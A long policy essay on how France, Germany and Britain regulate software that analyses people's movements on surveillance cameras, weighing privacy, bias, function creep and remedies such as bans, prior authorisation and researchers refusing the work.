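France passed a law on algorithmic video before using the technology at the 2024 Olympics. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to flag events specified in advance, but prohibited facial recognition, biometric identification and any processing of biometric data. It applied to images from security cameras and from aircraft such as drones, according to the official commentary of the Conseil constitutionnel, the country's constitutional court. More than sixty members of parliament challenged the law, but the court let the video provisions stand, with reservations about how the authorities must interpret them (Conseil constitutionnel, 2023). Under one of these, a prefect, the state's local representative, must end an authorisation immediately once its conditions are no longer met.

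The trial left open whether the French law's ban on biometric data covers skeletons, because its software didn't need keypoints. If "biometric data" has the GDPR's meaning, a product that extracted skeletons too crude to identify anyone would be legal. Under the AI Act's wider definition, the same skeletons would be biometric data and the French law would exclude them. A supplier who wanted to add pose estimation to catch falls, which the Paris software detected poorly, would need that question settled first.

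Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport safety, but in April 2025 the constitutional court struck out the extension because it had no link, even indirect, to the original bill. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) cites that ruling in a submission against another law. The court had ruled only on procedure, so parliament could try again.

Article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Games renewed the trial until the end of 2027. In *Amendement N° CL22*, Molac and Huwart (2025) called the trial's results very mixed and warned that renewal would make mass surveillance ordinary and could open the way to face recognition. The committee rejected their amendment. A bill on public order then proposed running the trial until 31 December 2030 and extending it to buildings open to the public and their surroundings.

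In June 2026 a committee deleted this article by adopting *Amendement N° CL513* (K/Bidi and Faucillon, 2026). The government got it restored in July, arguing in the text published by the Assemblée nationale that the permitted purposes would stay strictly the same. On 21 July the chamber debated the compromise that members of both houses had negotiated (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026*, 2026). If the final law kept the restored article, the trial runs until the end of 2030; otherwise it ends in December 2027.

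The CNIL, France's data protection authority, considers shoplifting detectors such as Veesion's unlawful for now. It holds that customers have a right under the GDPR to object to the analysis of their behaviour, but they have no practical way to use that right when software examines everyone who walks in. Only legislation can set the right aside, and no such law exists for shops. The objection applies whether or not the software identifies anyone, and however accurate it is. A shop could meet the objection by analysing only customers who agree, but shoplifters are unlikely to agree.

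Members of parliament have tried to pass the missing law. The Assemblée nationale's committee report describes the proposal as a way to measure how much the technology really helps in shops and shopping centres particularly exposed to theft and assault. According to the Assemblée nationale, under the version adopted by the lower house, the software may flag predetermined events that could indicate theft, the GDPR continues to apply, and shops must inform the public beforehand. Shoppers would see a notice at the door, but could avoid the software only by shopping elsewhere.

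In the Olympic trial, the CNIL, like Hamburg's authority, is helping to shape a system that it may later have to judge. According to the minutes of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the committee's chair described the CNIL to its president as the authority that both supports and supervises the experiment.

### Britain's planned framework

Britain has no specific statute for police use of face recognition or movement analysis. Police rely on common-law powers, official guidance, and data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. That reasoning would also apply to a force that chose for itself which movements were suspicious.

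The Home Office, the interior ministry, began a public consultation in December 2025 on replacing this patchwork. Face recognition prompted the consultation, but the ministry also asked whether a new law should cover "inferential" technology, which analyses the body and its movements to infer a person's emotions or actions. Its example is software that monitors live cameras at a known suicide spot and alerts the police when somebody paces there repeatedly. Few people would object to that use, and respondents might have answered differently if the example had been software that flags pacing outside a bank, although the two programs could be identical.

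The proposal treats identification, inference and the recognition of objects such as bags or jackets as separate categories that one law might cover. This fits the technology better than the GDPR does, because protection doesn't depend on whether a skeleton could identify anyone. The ministry also proposed that necessity and proportionality should apply to both inferential and biometric tools.

In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, supported responsible police use and insisted that data protection law must stay central. In 2022, however, it had warned organisations against immature emotion-analysis technology, and named gait analysis as one of the methods.

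On 4 November 2026, the government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it intends to legislate for biometrics, face recognition "and similar technologies", covering other public bodies as well as the police. A new independent body will take over and expand the work of existing regulators. In serious cases, this body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using a technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The government also promised independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, but not disability, although people who move unusually are the most obvious group for movement software to misjudge.

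The announcement's most concrete rule on when police may use a technology will require officers to believe that wanted people could be in an area before they scan faces there. Behaviour detection has no obvious equivalent, because it looks for acts by people the police don't already know about. The closest would be Baden-Württemberg's requirement that the site have unusually high crime. Shops will get a separate code of practice for face recognition, so a British shop that analyses gestures would still have to work out its duties from general data protection law.

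William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) and listed what it leaves open. He asked who will decide whether an individual technology works and is acceptable, how the rules will be enforced on businesses, and whether the new body will have enough money. He also considers it essential that Parliament can add further technologies later. The details are due in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet presented to Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

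## The arguments over restricting use

Legislators in Germany, France and Britain are still deciding where police and shops may analyse how people move. Supporters of the software often compare it with a police officer watching live video, and opponents with a square that has no cameras.

### Stick figures and dark screens

Fraunhofer IOSB, which develops the Mannheim software, makes the most detailed case that it protects privacy. An ordinary police camera records every passer-by in full detail, and officers can look at any of them. Software that works on stick figures needs no face or name and could keep the police screens pixelated until it detects a possible assault. In news.save.ch's *Intelligent video surveillance with more privacy*, Markus Müller of the institute calls this "cascaded anonymization". City officials in Mannheim hope their black monitor will have the same effect.

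Fraunhofer IOSB has designed a system with three modes. In the default mode, the operator sees only pixelated video. An alarm from the software or the operator switches the system to an assessment mode with a clear picture. If the operator confirms the incident, an investigation mode unlocks the most intrusive functions, including automatic tracking and biometric identification, until the incident is over. At an airport, for example, the software would look for unattended luggage. Once the operator confirmed an alarm, they could search the last 15 minutes of video for the person who left the bag and have the software trace where that person went.

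Such a system could greatly reduce how much officers see. Seventy cameras film 1,680 hours of video a day. If the software raised 100 alerts a day and each opened a camera's picture for a minute, officers would see 100 minutes of video, or about 0.1 per cent. That would benefit people who dislike the idea of a bored officer zooming in on them.

Felix Ruppert, a legal scholar at the University of Munich, replies that behaviour analysis adds another intrusion to ordinary video surveillance rather than replacing it. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Harte Kritik an der KI-Überwachung* that the Berlin police also store the normal video, with recognisable faces, for up to a month. After an alert, officers may extract a face from the recording and compare it with data from the internet to identify the person. Berlin's ban on biometric identification evidently covers the behaviour analysis but not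 this later step.

Stick figures are also less anonymous than they look, since software has recognised people from skeletons alone in laboratory tests. Fraunhofer IOSB itself concedes that smart surveillance intrudes on privacy in more ways and more intensely, and creates new potential for misuse. Müller promoted cascaded anonymisation but also recommended software that searches recordings for hair colour, accessories and body size. He said these features are mostly unsuitable for identifying anyone and that investigators would need a legal basis for the search.

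Fraunhofer IOSB acknowledges that the dark screen also can't be introduced until the system detects dangerous situations reliably. Eight years after the Mannheim project began, officers there still watch ordinary screens.

Whether the software improves privacy depends on what it replaces. Mannheim's police had already filmed and watched the city's crime hotspots without analysis software, so keeping the screens dark would reduce what officers see. Berlin's first permanent video surveillance of a public space, at Kottbusser Tor, introduced cameras, stored video and automatic analysis at the same time. The software protects people's privacy there only in comparison with permanent video surveillance without it, which Berlin never had.

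### Tools with many uses

Another argument against restriction is that the same methods serve care, sport and safety. Fraunhofer IOSB's three modes also work in nursing homes, in a system called NurseEye. Software checks the video for falls and deletes it immediately if nobody has fallen. If it detects a fall, the nearest nurse gets an alarm by phone and sees an anonymised video. The nurse gets the full live picture only after confirming the emergency. A law against the underlying method would ban this system too, and no law could confine a published method to hospitals, because a pose network works equally well on patients and demonstrators.

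This is a strong argument against banning pose estimation, but few critics propose that. Most restrictions apply to uses, and a law can distinguish a nurse's fall alarm from a police watchlist by who runs the system and what it reports. Broadly worded rules are harder to get right. The Home Office's consultation gave detecting that somebody has collapsed and detecting lies with a polygraph as examples of the same "inferential" category. A single rule for that category would cover both, although one may lead to calling an ambulance and the other to accusing someone of lying.

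### Leaving the field to others

If scrupulous developers stop, less scrupulous ones may take their customers. Waelen (2023), in *Computer vision, surveillance, and social control*, notes that IBM and other American companies paused sales of face recognition to police after learning that it could support discrimination. China's SenseTime and Russia's NTechLab kept growing. Carsten Simons, who runs the German surveillance company LivEye, is moving key technologies back to Germany. "We need to master the technology ourselves," he says in heise online's *Head of a video surveillance company*.

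This is a good argument against relying on companies to hold back voluntarily, but a much weaker one against a law restricting use. If Germany banned behaviour detection on public squares, the police couldn't use a Chinese supplier's system there either. A ban could still deprive German developers of their test sites and first customers, and so weaken them abroad. Waelen instead concludes from the same facts that governments' dependence on surveillance companies gives those companies a worrying amount of power.

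### Moving about unobserved

Critics say that people should be able to cross a city without the state examining them unless it has a reason to, whereas software that scores every passer-by examines everyone to find a reason. Germany's Constitutional Court has recognised a right not to have the state record one's movements arbitrarily and not to live with a constant feeling of surveillance, and Ruppert argues that such software is hard to reconcile with this right. According to ActuIA, the French regulator CNIL fears that too many such cameras "would change our relationship to public space".

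Waelen (2023) argues in *Computer Vision's implications for human autonomy* that anonymity matters even to people with nothing to hide, because it gives them room to try out who they want to be. Constant monitoring may also keep people from doing the right thing out of conviction, because they would be acting under compulsion.

Defenders of the software can reply that people in public squares have always been observed. Police officers look at passers-by, judge their posture and remember some of their faces, while software that deletes each pose skeleton after a few seconds stores less about them than a nearby shopkeeper would remember. But an officer can watch only a few people at a time, and those people can usually see the officer. Software can analyse everyone in view, all day, without anyone noticing.

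This objection applies even to software that never makes mistakes, such as the system Waelen imagines, which punishes people for crossing an empty street against the rules. One answer is that a society that doesn't want to punish jaywalking should repeal the rule, not rely on the police to miss it. But legislators have written many petty rules on the assumption that the police would enforce them only occasionally, and reviewing them all would take far longer than adding an alert to a camera system. Software that reports only punches and kicks is very different from Waelen's example, so the strength of the objection depends largely on whether the list of alerts stays short.

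### From fights to begging

Critics warn of function creep, the gradual extension of a system to purposes its operators did not announce. Ruppert objects that Berlin's law doesn't specify which behaviour triggers an alert, so the police can interpret the law as they need. They may not have to retrain the software to extend its use. The Mannheim system already distinguishes sitting from standing, and an alert can also depend on place and duration. A rule that flagged anyone who sat outside a bank for 20 minutes would find people begging. Spotting a protest march would take little more than counting people walking in the same direction, and both tasks are easier than detecting a fight.

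Cities have already used automated video surveillance for purposes that were vague or could be expanded. La Quadrature du Net's *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022) reports that Marseille worked with the company SNEF to detect "abnormal" behaviour, and that Roubaix installed BriefCam software, which can follow individual people. At Willesden Green, TfL extended a safety trial after six months to include identifying fare evaders, without any new law.

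Supporters can point out that every extension needs a decision, and lawmakers can refuse it. French law stopped SNCF and RATP from testing re-identification by clothing. Some extensions would also be welcome, such as letting Baden-Württemberg's software look for people who have collapsed. The French and London cases suggest that a closed list in a statute limits function creep much better than an operator's own policy.

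A rule limiting the software to crime would allow more uses each time an English council issued a Public Space Protection Order. These orders ban unwanted conduct in a particular area, and breaking one is an offence. JUSTICE (2026), a British law reform charity, therefore wants to limit such technology to preventing and detecting serious harm, and explicitly excludes conduct that is criminal only because of an order.

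### Consent on a public square

Commuters can avoid being analysed by software at Berlin's Kottbusser Tor underground station only by not using the station, whereas patients can refuse to let a clinic film their walk. Niklas Schrader of Berlin's Left party says the city is creating a level of surveillance that people can hardly escape, and that everyone filmed must expect the police to reuse their data to train AI. According to La Quadrature du Net, the town of Suresnes, near Paris, let the company XXII train its algorithms on the local population.

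A sign can show people that there is a camera but can hardly explain what the software infers from their movements. Individual opt-outs would create a new problem, because the system would have to recognise objectors in order to ignore them. It could recognise them by their faces or their walk, or they could wear a marker, but then everyone on the square could see that they didn't want the police to analyse them.

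The police can answer that they don't rely on consent, because parliament decides for everyone, just as it does with speed cameras. The Mannheim surveys also suggest that many residents like police cameras. This answer is reasonable if the public and parliament know what they are approving. But most respondents in Mannheim's second survey hadn't heard of the cameras, and the Berlin police won't disclose which movements their software looks for. Tourists and many migrants also can't vote for the parliament.

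The CNIL (2023) says that only a law or decree can authorise this kind of camera analysis in France, and parliament hasn't passed such a law for shops.

### Who bears the errors

Police install these cameras where crime is high, so any errors fall most heavily on the people who spend their days there. Suppose the software has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a person each time they cross a square. A resident who crosses twice a day has a 52 per cent chance of at least one false alert in a year (1 − 0.999⁷³⁰), if the errors are independent. A street cleaner or rough sleeper who passes the cameras 20 times a day can expect about seven false alerts a year. The error rate would probably be higher for someone with an unusual walk.

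Supporters of pose-based surveillance argue that it can be fairer than an officer, who may notice skin colour or clothes before anything else. Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues prefer pose-based methods partly because these methods don't recognise faces, and call the results "gender and racial-neutral" (*Understanding Ethics, Privacy, and Regulations in Smart Video Surveillance for Public Safety*, 2022).

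Networks can infer a person's sex from a skeleton fairly well, so that claim goes too far. The system that Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues propose also gives each person a number that stays the same from camera to camera. It stores the number with the time, the camera, the actions it recognised and a score for how unusual the behaviour was. A person who limps could therefore build up a record of unusual behaviour without anyone seeing their face.

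Software could still reduce bias if it directed officers to punches rather than to people they already distrust. But an officer who opens an alert sees the ordinary camera image, so the officer's prejudices can affect who gets stopped. A police force could test whether the software reduces bias by comparing the people officers stop after an alert with those they stop on their own initiative.

### Comparing the remedies

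Critics and regulators have proposed several remedies. The table shows how far each one addresses the three worries about movement tracking.

| Remedy | Recognising people | Inferring traits | Judging behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban in public places | Yes | Yes, through additional bans | Unclear |
| Bans by purpose, as in the EU's AI Act | Mainly live police searches, with exceptions | Some traits, and emotions at work and school | Hardly |
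| Prior authorisation with published error rates | Yes, if the law covers it | Mainly inaccurate inferences | Yes, if the law covers it |
| Licence terms | Only for users of that model | Only for users of that model | Depends on the meaning of "surveillance" |
| Ethics review or refusal by researchers | May slow new methods | May slow new methods | May slow new methods |

### A general ban

The broadest proposal came in June 2021, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. It was a joint opinion from the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators, and the EDPS, which supervises privacy in the EU's own institutions. They called for a ban on AI that recognises human features, including faces and gait, in publicly accessible places "in any context" (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of civil-society groups, welcomed the call.

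The two bodies argued that remote identification processes the data of a huge number of people to find a few, and that nobody had worked out how to inform those people properly. They rejected the draft law's distinction between live and later identification, because police could identify demonstrators afterwards and so discourage people from demonstrating. They saw the same threat in private security as in policing. They wrote that exceptions for serious crime would not help much, because there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running the system continuously.

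They also wanted to ban using biometric data to sort people by any ground of discrimination listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age and disability. That would have banned using cameras to classify passers-by as old or disabled, which the final AI Act doesn't prohibit. They would have allowed emotion recognition only for narrow purposes such as health and research.

It is unclear whether the proposed ban covers software that detects punches. The ban includes "behavioral signals", which could describe a punch, but the argument for it is about identifying people. In the press release *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), the heads of the two bodies warned that remote identification "means the end of anonymity" in public places. A police force could therefore argue that its software detects events, not human features, and keep using it. If a court read the ban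 broadly enough to stop that, the ban might also cover drowning alarms at public pools. Under either reading, the ban would not apply to warehouses and other workplaces closed to the public.

A general ban could also have drawbacks. The Home Office says that fixed face-recognition cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The police would lose those arrests under a ban. Crime in the area also fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year, though that alone doesn't show that the cameras caused the fall. Behaviour detection has no comparable published record, so it is much harder to say what would be lost if it were banned.

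### Bans by purpose

Legislators chose narrower bans for the AI Act. These bans allow most useful applications, but operators can avoid them, for example by reporting "punching" instead of "aggression" or by searching recorded footage instead of live video.

The EDPB and EDPS warned in 2021 that the conditions attached to the EU's draft bans could make them meaningless in practice. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advises Britain against copying the EU law, because the law's safeguards are "at best vague" and sometimes easy to get round.

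Rules that apply only to the police leave another gap, because a shopping centre can run the same software and call the police when the software raises an alert. In *Two Cameras, Two Rules*, William Page proposes consistent standards for public and private users of live face recognition. JUSTICE also wants the law to cover companies that use such tools for law enforcement in places like shops, parks and leisure centres. Britain's planned code for businesses could narrow the gap if someone enforces it.

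### Permission first, with published error rates

Prior authorisation would require an operator to get approval for each use and show how well the system works. JUSTICE wants independent approval for the highest-risk uses, such as live biometrics, as well as public registers, deployment records and accuracy figures for different groups of people. It would also require scientific validity, which should rule out deception detection based on walking. But a validity test can't protect someone from an accurate inference, such as a correct detection of early Parkinson's disease.

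This is the only remedy in the table that directly addresses false alarms. The main difficulty is that nobody can measure the error rate on a real square before the cameras are running there. To estimate a detection rate of about 80 per cent to within ten percentage points, evaluators need around 62 real incidents (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1²). The software at Hansaplatz identified eleven in three months. At that pace, collecting 62 would take about 17 months. A sensible authority would therefore approve a trial with a fixed end date and a log of every alert, and decide on permanent use only after seeing the results.

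Operators could get round such a system by keeping the software in a trial indefinitely or by testing it on acted fights. They could also lower its sensitivity so that it raises almost no false alarms but misses more real incidents, so an authority would have to require the rates of false alarms and missed incidents at the same settings. An update after approval could make the published figures out of date. The EDPB and EDPS complained that the draft AI Act left unclear how large a change would require a new assessment. They also noted that a manufacturer can't foresee every use of its product, so whoever runs the cameras has to assess the risks at each site.

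Rules need updating as the technology changes. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends that Parliament set general rules and safeguards in a main law and leave the detail to secondary legislation. This would allow faster updates, but it would also let ministers widen the list of permitted alerts with less debate.

### Licences, ethics review and refusal

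Developers can try to prevent surveillance uses before a regulator gets involved. Some body models come with a licence that bans surveillance, which could cover all three worries if a court read "surveillance" broadly. But an operator can choose a model without such a ban, and only the licensor can enforce it.

Researchers can also refuse to do the work. The best-known example is Joseph Redmon, who as a graduate student at the University of Washington created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast program that finds objects, including people, in pictures. Pose systems often use such a detector to find people before looking for their joints. In February 2020 Redmon said on Twitter that he had stopped computer-vision research because its military uses and threat to privacy "eventually became impossible to ignore", as The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reports.

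Redmon was responding to a debate about NeurIPS, a major AI conference, which had just started asking authors to describe how their work might affect society. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) describes the exchange. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that predicting such effects is hard and best left to specialists. Redmon called it "a really bad argument" that researchers needn't think about the effects because other people could do it for them. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, thought Redmon could have achieved more by staying and using his reputation to raise awareness. Others suggested working only on medical images.

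Other developers continued YOLO after Redmon left. By June 2020, three of them had produced a fourth version (El Bruno, 2020), and Clark (2020) was already reporting in *Import AI 201* on another new version from someone else. The surveillance system that Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues proposed in 2022 uses YOLOv5 to find people before it estimates their poses. Redmon's departure therefore didn't keep YOLO out of surveillance, as one would expect with a popular open-source program. It may have influenced other researchers' choices, but projects that were never started can't be counted.

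Redmon believed that researchers would not develop face recognition if enough of them considered its harms. A refusal that broad would have more effect than one person leaving the field, but it would need companies and foreign laboratories to join in. The worry about leaving the field to others is therefore justified in this case.

Ethics review is a less drastic step for researchers than quitting. It can change a study before it starts, for example by requiring consent from the people in the training footage. Guides for such decisions include *Intelligente Videoüberwachung* by Koch, Held and colleagues, published by the University of Tübingen's ethics centre. But reviewers see a proposal or a paper, not the product somebody later builds from it. Some computer-vision papers describe people as "objects", which can make a surveillance method look harmless. A company that develops its own software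 may never have to submit it to a university or a conference for review.
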